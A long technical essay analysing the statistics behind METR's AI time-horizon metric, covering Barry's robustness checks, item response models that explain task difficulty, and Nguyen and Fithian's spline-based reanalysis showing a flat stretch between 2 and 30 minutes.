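Adding more long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise. According to METR, Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. This was enough for only a few months. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the chart. By the time METR had added much longer tasks in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing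 AI capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

### Barry's test of the assumptions

Because so few tasks constrain the far end of the curve, its assumed shape matters more. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explained a mistake in the fit and then tried many other ways of fitting the curve. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then the longest and therefore the most sensitive to the choice of fit.

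The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice called regularisation, to keep a curve from fitting noise. When METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%.

A shallow curve lengthens a strong system's horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon. The data fix the curve's height at those shorter lengths, and the slope then determines where it falls to 50%. If the success rate is 80% at one hour, for example, the curve reaches 50% at four hours with a slope of 1 and at 5 hours and 40 minutes with a slope of 0.8. For weak systems, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the penalty tended to shorten their 50% horizons. It generally lowered 80% horizons for all systems.

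Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve in the same way. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, so each failure on one has a large effect on the fit. Barry showed the size of this effect by editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit only improved its results, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

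This is a defect in the method, since doing better on easy tasks should never make a system look worse. The large drop occurred only for Claude Opus 4.6, but it could also occur for any later system that comes as close to the end of a suite.

One remedy is to give all AI systems the same slope. Barry's percentages imply that this raises the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 0.6 to 0.84, which shortens its 50% horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes and lengthens its 80% horizon from 70 to about 95 minutes. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so rankings no longer depend on which success rate is chosen.

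Barry compared how well the methods predicted held-out results. He left out one system's runs on one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every combination of system and family. The shared slope did best on both of his measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this using 12 measures, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of them. Separate slopes apparently add more noise than information, which is a good reason to prefer the shorter horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

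Barry also tried replacing the formula with a monotone spline, which here is a flexible, never-rising curve made of joined pieces. He fitted a separate spline for each AI system, and these did not predict better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think this is probably because the splines were separate, and they got better results from a single spline shared by all systems. Across all the reasonable methods Barry tried, including splines, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Compared with METR's usual fit, the alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

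### Public tasks and noisy times

Barry's largest single change came from excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, rather than from changing the curve. Leaving them out lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other systems the horizon moved by only 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards.

The drop is consistent with Witkin's suspicion that AI systems have memorised public solutions, but the details suggest another explanation. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5 on four of the five tasks. On two of them, the success rate rose from 0% and 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good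 at other tasks of that kind. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This inflates the horizons of systems whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human times widens the intervals only modestly, but Barry is concerned that it also biases the estimate upward.

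He tried two corrections. Capping all human times at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. He also added more noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. This extrapolation is shaky because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

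These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, some of them worked back from the percentage changes that Barry gives:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual fit | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes set to success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Usual fit, corrected for noisy times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
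| Shared slope, corrected for noisy times | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |

Correcting for noise barely changes the shared-slope estimate and brings the two fits within 15 minutes of each other at 50%. All the 50% estimates lie inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but every alternative is shorter than 12 hours. Eight hours is probably a better central estimate on these points alone. Allowing for people's failed attempts would raise it again, by 28 to 47% if ErnestScribbler's general result applies here.

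Barry considers all these choices less important than which tasks are in the suite and the fact that human time is a very imperfect measure of difficulty for AI systems. Every fit in his note still bases a task's difficulty on its human time alone. He left models in which tasks with the same human time can differ in difficulty for later.

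## Item response models that explain difficulty by task properties

Psychometricians have calculated the difficulty of test questions from the questions' properties since the 1970s, and METR's time horizon belongs to the family of models they built to do this. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, call the Rasch model descriptive because it gives every question a difficulty without explaining it. An explanatory model calculates the difficulties from covariates, which are measured properties of the questions, and METR uses only one, human completion time.

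### Fischer's sum of operations

The psychometrician Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model in 1973. Fischer started from the idea that the difficulty of a question depends on the difficulty of the mental operations needed to solve it. The model adds these up:

difficulty = weight₁ × count₁ + weight₂ × count₂ + …

Experts set the counts in advance by deciding how many times each question requires each operation. The statistician then estimates the weights from people's answers, where a weight is the number of logits that one use of an operation adds to a question's difficulty.

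On a hypothetical calculus test, differentiating a polynomial adds 0.5 logits to a question's difficulty, using the chain rule adds 1, and using the quotient rule adds 1.5.

| Differentiate | Polynomials | Function inside a function | Quotient | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ + 2x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (x² + 1)⁵ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (x² + 1)/(x³ − 2) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ((x² + 1)/(x³ − 2))⁵ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

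Someone with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance of getting the first question right, 50% for the second, 38% for the third and 12% for the fourth. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate the fourth question's difficulty before anyone has tried it. The ordinary Rasch model can't do this because it estimates a question's difficulty from answers to that question.

Fischer's own test had 29 calculus questions and eight operations, as Baghaei and Kubinger (2015) report in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*. All the operations except the product rule and the exponential function had a clear effect on difficulty. The calculated difficulties correlated at 0.87 with those from the Rasch model, so eight weights accounted for about three quarters of the variation in difficulty among the 29 questions.

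The model can be used only if the Rasch model fits the answers at least roughly, since otherwise there are no meaningful difficulties to explain. There must also be fewer operations than questions. Baghaei and Kubinger warn that mistakes in the table of counts badly distort the weights.

Statisticians usually test the model by checking whether the Rasch model, which gives every question its own difficulty, fits significantly better, and it often does. When Kubinger analysed a university statistics exam, the statistical steps each question required did not explain the difficulties well enough. The model fitted as well as the Rasch model only after he included each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, which affected difficulty but had nothing to do with knowing statistics.

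A model can also fail this test when it explains most of the variation in difficulty. In a study of 2,612 Taiwanese students solving problems with fractions, the difficulties calculated from task properties had a correlation of 0.95 with the Rasch difficulties, yet the Rasch model still fitted significantly better. With that many students, even small errors in the calculated difficulties are statistically significant.

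### Adding residual difficulty

De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls Fischer's model rather unrealistic because it implies that the covariates explain difficulty perfectly. His remedy is the one used in ordinary regression, an error term:

difficulty = weighted sum of covariates + residual

The residual difficulty is the part that the covariates don't predict. The model treats it as a random draw for each question from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation of this distribution, which I will call the residual spread, is one more number to estimate. Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004) worked out models of this kind in "Models with item and item group predictors", a chapter in De Boeck and Wilson's book *Explanatory Item Response Models* (2004).

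De Boeck tried the residual on 316 psychology students' answers to a questionnaire about verbal aggression. Each of the 24 questions described a frustrating situation and an aggressive reaction to it. A question's difficulty is how reluctant people are to answer yes. The covariates were whether someone else was to blame, whether the reaction was cursing, scolding or shouting, and whether the question asked if the student would want to react that way or actually would.

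For a question about wanting to scold when a bus fails to stop, Wilson and De Boeck added up the effects of the question's properties and got a difficulty of −0.70, while the Rasch model gave −0.57. The gap of 0.13 logits is this question's residual, apart from estimation error. Over all 24 questions, De Boeck found that the properties explained 87.5% of the variance in difficulty, with a residual spread of only 0.4 logits.

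Even so, adding the residual more than doubled the uncertainty about the covariates' effects. The standard error of the difference between wanting and doing rose from 0.06 to 0.15 logits. The students gave more than 7,500 answers, but to only 24 questions, so a few unusual questions could have produced part of the difference. A model without a residual does not account for this possibility, and De Boeck warns that its effects may look more reliable than they are.

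METR's data have the same structure, with thousands of runs on only 228 tasks. METR's curve has no residual term for task difficulty, but METR resamples whole task families, which keeps the confidence intervals from being far too narrow.

### A reading scale with units taken from text

MetaMetrics's Lexile scale measures reading ability in units based on features of text. Nguyen and Fithian call it a forerunner of METR's method. In *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework*, Stenner (1996) compares measuring reading to measuring temperature. A reader's score should not depend on which test they took, just as any working thermometer should show the same temperature.

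The Lexile formula has two covariates, average sentence length and the average log frequency of the words, according to TextProject. Long sentences and rare words make a text harder. A computer can calculate both covariates from the text, so it can place a new book on the scale before anyone has answered questions about it. Readers are measured on the same scale, and 180 Lexiles equal one logit, according to MetaMetrics' *Empirical Lexile Measures for Words* (2017). Under the Rasch model, a reader who scores 180 Lexiles higher than another has 2.7 times the odds of answering a given question correctly.

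The Lexile formula predicts difficulty well, but older formulas do nearly as well. Burdick's *Comparisons of Various Text Complexity Equations*, which comes from MetaMetrics itself, reports correlations between predicted and measured difficulty on five reading tests. The correlations range from 0.74 to 0.94 for Lexile and from 0.70 to 0.94 for the much older Flesch formula. These results support using text features to predict difficulty more than they support using Lexile specifically.

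Single questions can still be much harder or easier than their text suggests. When MetaMetrics doesn't know the difficulty of a computer-generated question, it draws one at random from a bell curve centred on the text's difficulty, which amounts to adding a residual. In an example from MetaMetrics' *Background on Empirical Validation of Text Complexity* (2018), question difficulties ranged over 471 Lexiles, or 2.6 logits, with a negligible effect on readers' scores. MetaMetrics concludes that the variation is probably random and unbiased. Random, unbiased residuals cancel out over enough questions, but residuals would not cancel if one test's questions were mostly harder than its texts suggest and another's were mostly easier.

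The link between text features and difficulty also holds only for certain kinds of writing. The Lexile scale is for prose, and *Assessment of the Lexile Framework* notes that it is not meant for poetry or texts such as menus. A menu's short sentences don't make it easy in the way a children's story is. METR has the same problem when it compares software tasks with visual computer use.

### The time horizon as a model with one covariate

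Barry's version of METR's fit, in which all AI systems share a slope, is a linear logistic test model with one covariate and no residual. Written with human time t in minutes and logarithms to base 2, it is

logit(p) = ability − weight × log₂ t

The second term is the task's difficulty. The covariate is log₂ t, the number of doublings from one minute to the task's human time, and the weight is the number of logits each doubling adds to the difficulty. Barry's results imply a slope of 0.84 on the natural logarithmic scale that METR's formula uses. A doubling is 0.69 on that scale, so the equivalent weight is about 0.58 logits per doubling.

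Dividing ability by the weight converts logits into doublings of human time. An AI system with an ability of 4 logits has a 50% chance of completing a task that is 4/0.58 = 6.9 doublings above one minute, or about two hours. The time horizon is therefore the system's ability expressed in human time, just as a Lexile score is a reader's ability expressed in units of text difficulty.

METR usually fits a separate slope for each AI system, so a doubling of human time adds more difficulty for some systems than for others. A task therefore has no single difficulty that applies to all systems, and the fit does not belong to Fischer's family of models.

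The formula can include more covariates, such as whether a task has images, which made suite B's tasks harder in the invented example of Old and New. The weight of that covariate could be estimated only if at least one AI system attempted both tasks with images and tasks without them. Other covariates could also replace human time entirely, such as the ratings of what each task demands that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

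### Typical tasks and the average over tasks

Leaving out the residual changes what the success curve describes. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one logit of difficulty, the residual spread is two doublings (two logits), and an AI system has a 50% horizon of two hours.

A typical task has a residual of zero. The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the system reaches 80% on typical tasks that are 1.39 doublings shorter than its horizon. These tasks are shorter by a factor of 2.6, so the 80% horizon for typical tasks is 46 minutes.

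Other 46-minute tasks are harder or easier than the typical one, on which the system has an 80% chance of success. Its chance is 35% on a task whose residual is one spread above zero and 97% on a task whose residual is one spread below. The drop of 45 percentage points is larger than the gain of 17 because success can't exceed 100%, so the average over all 46-minute tasks is only 70%. Tasks have to be 26 minutes long, or 4.7 times shorter than the horizon, for the average to reach 80%.

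| Human time | Success on a typical task | Average success over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 90% | 80% |
| 46 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 12% | 22% |

The average curve is flatter than the typical one on both sides of the 50% point. On eight-hour tasks, the average is higher because some of them are unusually easy for their length. If the residuals are symmetrical and have the same spread at every length, the two curves cross at 50%, so the 50% horizon doesn't change.

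A common approximation calculates the flattening without averaging, by dividing the slope by √(1 + (s/1.7)²), where s is the residual spread in logits. With a spread of 2, the slope falls by a factor of 1.54 and the 50% horizon is 4.4 times the 80% horizon, close to the exact factor of 4.7. For De Boeck's questionnaire, where the residual spread is only 0.4, the formula predicts a flattening of about 3%. Adding the residual increased the estimated covariate effects by 0 to 4%.

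METR's fit estimates something close to the average curve, because it combines the results of all tasks without distinguishing the unusually hard ones. That is the right curve for someone who knows only how long a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian also base the time horizon on average success, even though their model includes residual difficulty, so leaving out residual difficulty does little harm to the 50% horizon.

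The 80% horizon is easier to misread. In the example, the system succeeds 90% of the time on an ordinary 26-minute task, so treating 26 minutes as the limit of 80% reliability on such tasks would be too pessimistic. Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts METR's 80% horizons off by an order of magnitude.

The factor of 4.7 lies within the four- to sixfold range that Kwa and colleagues measured, so a residual spread of this size could account for METR's shallow curves. Repeated runs support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, if a fit without a residual were right, all of an AI system's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%. Residual difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because some tasks may suit one system and not another.

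### Three ways to set a task's difficulty

A researcher can estimate each difficulty freely from AI results, fix it by the covariate, or combine the two by estimating a residual.

| Difficulties | Needs | Assumes | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated freely (Rasch model) | AI results on every task, and shared AI systems to link suites | One ability per system and one difficulty per task | Abilities and difficulties in logits, without outside units |
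| Fixed by the covariate (METR) | Human times for every task, but no shared AI systems | Human time gives the difficulty, in the same way in every suite | Abilities in units of human time |
| Covariate plus residual (mixture) | Human times, and several AI systems on many of the same tasks | Residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero in every suite | Abilities in units of human time, task difficulties, and typical and average curves |

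The designs differ in how many parameters they estimate. With 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, the Rasch model has 253 parameters, which is 26 abilities plus 228 difficulties, minus one to fix the zero point. The fit with a shared slope has only 27, one ability for each system and one weight. The mixture adds the residual spread, for a total of 28, and then estimates each task's residual from the results.

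Researchers can also estimate difficulties freely and explain them afterwards. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 5,000 AI systems to 1,319 grade-school maths problems. They then had another AI system compare hard problems with easy ones and suggest explanations, which they tested on other problems. Problems where the solver has to derive a rate, ratio or percentage were about 2 logits harder than the rest. The roughly 1% of problems with a faulty reference answer were 3.7 logits harder, so a freely estimated difficulty also reflects mistakes by the people who made the test.

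Cui and colleagues also edited problems to add or remove a suggested feature and found that difficulty generally changed in the expected direction. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation. Few such experiments are possible with human completion time, because making a task longer usually changes its other properties too.

Explaining task difficulties after estimating them can also produce a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian describe a method that first fits a Rasch model, then fits a curve from human time to the estimated difficulties, and finally uses the curve to convert each system's ability into a human time. In their tests, this predicted success nearly as well as models that fit everything at once. It still requires enough AI results to place all the tasks on one scale before human time is used.

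The mixture can be used to link suites that share no AI systems, and to estimate how uncertain the link is. In the invented example with Old and New, the two systems were 7.9 doublings apart, but each suite had only two tasks. If the residual spread is two doublings, the average residual of two tasks has a standard error of 1.4 doublings. The gap between the systems then has a standard error of 2 doublings, even if the success rates are exact. With 50 tasks in each suite, the standard error of the gap would shrink to 0.4 doublings.

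Adding tasks doesn't average out the residuals in a suite if they all have the same sign. The images in suite B made every task three logits harder, so a hundred such tasks would have the same average error as two. The mixture assumes that residuals average zero in both suites, so it would produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

### How much weight the covariate carries

In the mixture, a task's estimated difficulty is a compromise between the difficulty its human time predicts and the difficulty the AI results suggest. The residual spread s and the standard error e of the estimate from AI results decide how much each of them counts. If both kinds of error follow bell curves, the weight on the AI results is

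s² / (s² + e²)

and the covariate gets the remainder.

Suppose a task's human time predicts a difficulty of 3 logits, while the AI results alone give an estimate of 6, with a standard error of 1. If the residual spread is 2, the AI results get a weight of 4/5 and the combined estimate is 5.4. If the residual spread is 0.5, they get a weight of 1/5 and the estimate is 3.6. With a spread of zero, the estimate is 3 whatever the AI results are, as in METR's fit. As the spread grows without limit, the estimate approaches 6, as in the Rasch model.

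The data determine where the estimate falls between these extremes. If difficulties estimated from AI results scatter around the predictions no more than chance would explain, the estimated residual spread is near zero, and the final estimates stay close to what human time predicts. If they scatter widely, the final estimates stay close to the AI results for tasks that have enough of them. A new task with no AI results gets the difficulty its human time predicts, with the residual spread as its uncertainty.

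The covariate is especially useful for tasks that every AI system fails. The Rasch model has no finite best estimate of such a task's difficulty, because a higher difficulty always fits the failures slightly better. The mixture keeps the estimate finite, because a difficulty far above the prediction would require an implausibly large residual.

Residuals also change how much a result counts in estimating an AI system's ability. Suppose that systems that solve most one-hour tasks have failed a particular one. METR's fit treats a new system's failure on that task like a failure on any other one-hour task. A model with residuals gives the task a higher difficulty, so the failure counts for less. This matters most when AI systems have attempted different tasks, because a system that was given the hard ones would otherwise look too weak. The drawback is that each system's horizon depends on the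 other systems' results, which METR avoids by fitting each system separately.

Part of the residual spread is error in the human times. If METR records a three-hour task as taking one hour, the task will look 1.6 doublings too hard for its length. Barry's estimate that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of the true time implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings, if the errors are log-normal. With a total residual spread of 2 doublings, such errors would account for over a third of the residual variance. Timing more people on each task would reduce this error, but not the variance that comes from some tasks being harder for AI systems than others of the same length.

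### When difficulty differs between AI systems

All three designs give each task one difficulty that applies to every AI system. Psychometricians use the term "differential item functioning" for departures from this assumption, where two groups of people with the same ability have different chances on the same question. De Boeck's example is maths problems that also require verbal comprehension, which are harder for a group with weaker language skills. In the aggression questionnaire, men were more inclined than equally aggressive women to say they would really curse or scold, while women were more inclined to say they would want to shout.

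When human time is the covariate, its weight may differ between AI systems. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one logit of difficulty for system A and half a logit for system B, and that A's 50% time horizon is one hour and B's is four hours. On four-hour tasks, A succeeds 12% of the time and B 50%. On 15-minute tasks both succeed 88% of the time, and on shorter ones A is better. B's lead depends on task length, so no single number describes it. A model with a shared weight would still produce a single number, but that number would depend on which task lengths were most common in the suite.

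A residual does not solve this problem, because each task has a single residual for all AI systems. If optimisation tasks became easier for only one new system, the mixture would average that system's results with those of the other systems. Claude Opus 4.6's sudden success on most RE-Bench tasks may be an example.

Such shifts distort comparisons between groups most when they all go in the same direction. De Boeck illustrates this with five questions whose difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for one group and −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 for another. The groups are equally able, and only the first two questions differ in difficulty. If the statistician links the groups by giving the questions the same average difficulty in both, the second group looks 0.4 logits less able and all five questions appear to differ.

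De Boeck then simulated tests of 20 questions, four of which differed in difficulty between two groups of people. When the differences cancelled out, every method of finding those four had an error rate below 10%. When the differences all favored the same group, the three standard methods misclassified 12 to 18% of the questions. Methods that treat differing questions as outliers misclassified at most 7%, but they work only if such questions are a minority.

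For AI systems, task difficulty is quite likely to shift in one direction, because companies train new systems on gradable tasks like METR's. If training makes such tasks easier without improving performance on other work as much, the item response model's ability estimates will include the whole improvement. Comparing tasks within the suite can't detect a shift that affects all of them equally.

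Researchers could look for uneven shifts by estimating task difficulties separately for older and newer AI systems. De Boeck did this for women and men and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of difficulties. A lower correlation between old and new AI systems would mean that the order of difficulty had changed. Plotting both sets against human time would also show whether the effect of doubling human time on difficulty had changed. The comparison would work only for tasks where both groups have mixed results, which excludes most of the longest tasks because older systems failed nearly all of them.

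## How AI difficulty rises with human time

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. They used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, and found a nearly straight line with one flat stretch, from about 2 to 30 minutes.

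They built two statistical models and compared both with Barry's fit, in which all AI systems share a slope. This is a harder test than comparing them with METR's usual fit, which predicts less well.

### One curve for all AI systems

Model 1 replaces the straight line with a curve, f:

logit(p) = ability − weight × f(log₂ t)

Here t is again human time in minutes, and the conversion function f turns human time into expected difficulty. f is a monotone spline, so it can bend but never falls. Each AI system has its own ability, but all systems share f and the weight. If f is a straight line, Model 1 is the same as Barry's shared-slope fit.

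Nguyen and Fithian fix the arbitrary zero and unit of f in advance. An AI system has a 50% chance of success on a task when the weight times f equals the system's ability. Its time horizon is therefore the human time at which the difficulty curve f equals the ability divided by the weight.

Sharing one curve across the 26 systems gives much more data for estimating its shape. A single AI system solves nearly all tasks far below its ability and fails nearly all tasks far above it, so its results show the curve's shape only near its own horizon. The 26 systems' horizons are spread widely enough to cover most of the curve. Barry fitted his splines to one system at a time, so each spline had informative data only near that system's horizon.

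### Families, residuals and repeated runs

Model 2 uses the same kind of curve but allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + residual

logit(p) = ability − weight × difficulty

All tasks in a family share the family effect. If making crosswords is easier for AI systems than expected from the human times, the family effect lowers the difficulty of every crossword task. Each task also has its own residual. The spread of both can change with human time, so ten-hour tasks can vary either more or less in difficulty than ten-second ones. The family effect also makes METR's family weights unnecessary, since it already accounts for the similarity of related tasks.

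Model 2 predicts success on a new task by averaging over the difficulties the task might have. The variance of these difficulties is the family variance plus the residual variance.

The last part of Model 2 deals with repeated runs. METR's fit treats an AI system's six or eight runs on a task as independent. Under that fit, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian counted 83%.

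If each of six independent runs has a 50% chance of success, all six will have the same outcome only 3% of the time. That rises to 53% with a 90% chance of success and 94% with a 99% chance. Most of the expected 60% must therefore come from tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for the system. METR found unanimous sets on about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, where they should be rare.

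When a task suits one particular AI system, residual difficulty can't explain the resulting agreement between that system's runs, so Model 2 also includes a correlation between runs by the same system on the same task.

Because of this correlation, n repeated runs contain only about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.5, six runs are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ρ from the data. Barry had tried something similar in his March note for METR (2026), but he set ρ to 0.1 by hand, which makes six runs equivalent to four independent ones.

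### The flat stretch

The conversion function is close to a straight line below about 2 minutes and above about 30 minutes. It hardly rises between those points, so a 20-minute task is on average about as hard for AI systems as a 4-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

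Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds one logit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and a tenth of a logit inside it. A tenfold increase in human time, which is about 3.3 doublings, then adds about 3.3 logits outside the flat stretch and 0.33 inside it.

| | From 3 to 30 minutes | From 30 minutes to 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Added difficulty | 0.33 logits | 3.3 logits |
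| Weaker system's success on the longer task | 42% | 3% |
| Stronger system's success on the shorter task | 58% | 97% |

A system with a 3-minute horizon solves nearly half of the 30-minute tasks, but one with a 30-minute horizon almost never solves a 5-hour task.

Time horizons inside the flat stretch are also hard to measure. An error of 0.3 logits in a system's estimated ability changes its horizon by 23% where the curve is steep, but by a factor of eight where it is flat.

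METR's way of measuring human time may partly explain the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent much of the time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks that each take three minutes of real work could therefore have recorded times of 4 and 12 minutes but be equally difficult for an AI system. Timing people only after they have read the instructions would test this explanation.

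The mix of tasks could also matter. The suite has few tasks between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks, so the flat stretch consists mostly of HCAST's shorter tasks, and there is little evidence about exactly where it begins. Part of the rise before it could come from the switch from SWAA questions to HCAST tasks.

### Predicting results on new task families

A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each model predicted results it had not been fitted to. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group prevents a model from predicting one crossword task from the results on another.

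They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which are standard scores for probabilities. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. The Brier score uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is counted as 1 or 0.

The other two scores measure the accuracy of the time horizons directly. For the 50% horizon, the score counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one, because an accurate 80% horizon should have few failures below it. Since scores at a single success rate are noisy, Nguyen and Fithian averaged them over rates from 45 to 55% and from 75 to 85%.

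They calculated each score three times, weighting all tasks equally, weighting all task families equally, and using METR's compromise between the two. Both of their models had better average scores than the shared-slope fit on all 12 resulting measures.

Much of the improvement came from six AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. A straight line can't fit the flat stretch, which distorts the predictions most for systems whose horizons lie there. The new curves change these six horizons substantially, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly match the shared-slope fit. For the weakest, they differ mainly on long tasks, which those systems rarely solve.

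The evidence for the curve depends on all 26 AI systems together but is weak for any single one. Nguyen and Fithian calculated 95% intervals for how much their models improved the predictions for each system, and most of the intervals include zero. Any one system's corrected horizon is much less certain than the overall result.

### Two checks on an anchor

Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as one example of capability anchoring, which can use any measured property of tasks as the anchor. The method first estimates difficulties and abilities from the AI results, then fits a curve that maps the anchor to difficulty, and finally uses the curve to convert each ability into a value of the anchor. The shared-slope fit and Model 1 estimate the abilities and the curve at the same time. Model 2 uses the current curve to improve the difficulty and ability estimates, refits the curve, and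 repeats until the estimates converge.

The result is only as good as the anchor. Nguyen and Fithian list five requirements. They analyze two, predictiveness and comparability, and assume that METR's data meet the other three: that the tasks represent real work, that one ability per system and one difficulty per task are enough, and that human time is meaningful and well measured. Those are large assumptions, given Witkin's objections to the tasks and the errors Barry found in the human times.

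An anchor is predictive if it predicts how difficult tasks are for AI. If two AI systems have very different time horizons but nearly the same success rates on tasks at both horizons, the difference in horizons greatly exaggerates the difference in ability. The 3-to-30-minute column of the table shows an example.

To check how well human time predicts difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and compare their curve with a reference line. The line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. At that slope, human time accounts for about half of the variance in difficulty (0.71² ≈ 0.5). A curve at least as steep as the line indicates a good predictor. By this standard, human time is a good predictor over the suite as a whole but not between 2 and 30 minutes.

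The suite's very wide range of task lengths makes the overall check easier to pass. Human time easily separates a ten-second question from a ten-hour project, but it would account for much less of the variance in a suite where every task takes between one and four hours, even if the conversion function were the same.

If human completion time predicts AI difficulty poorly, that is a reason to doubt the anchor, but not necessarily the ability estimates. The AI results may still place tasks and systems consistently on one scale, and another property of the tasks might predict their difficulty better.

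Comparability means that equal ratios on the anchor represent equal gains in ability. Human time on METR's suite predicts difficulty well overall but fails this check. To show this, Nguyen and Fithian plot AI systems' predicted success rates against their release dates, with separate lines for seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours, each about four times the one before.

On a logit scale, the distance between two lines shows how much harder the longer tasks are. The shared-slope fit assumes all fourfold steps are equally large, so its plot can't reveal a problem. With Model 2, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, so an AI system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

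### What METR's chart measures

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from Model 2 without converting them into human time. They call these Rasch abilities. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, they chose both to bring the abilities as close as possible to the logarithms of METR's published time horizons. After this rescaling, the abilities of the leading AI systems accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the log horizons (R² = 0.996).

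The R² alone is not very impressive, since both sets of numbers rise over a huge range and the rescaling was designed to make them agree. More surprisingly, the abilities match METR's horizons better than Model 2's own horizons do. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Model 2's horizons were not rescaled in this way. But they differ from METR's mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, and shifting or stretching the whole scale could not remove a difference confined to one part of it.

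In the shared-slope fit, the logarithm of the horizon is the ability divided by the weight. Model 2 needs the conversion function to get from ability to human time, and plotting the abilities skips that step. The close match means that the two methods give largely the same abilities but convert them into human time differently. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the abilities match because a system's ability depends on its results on every task, so an error in one stretch of the curve has little effect on it. If the curve were much further from straight, the abilities would no longer match closely.

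The formula for the shared-slope fit suggests another reason. Maximum likelihood sets each system's ability so that the predicted weighted total of successes equals the actual one. Two systems with the same weighted total on the same tasks therefore get the same ability, even if one solved longer tasks. Replacing the straight line with a curve doesn't change this. *General capability* similarly describes METR's horizon as roughly an exponential function of the total score on the suite, which would make the logarithm of the horizon rise roughly linearly with the score.

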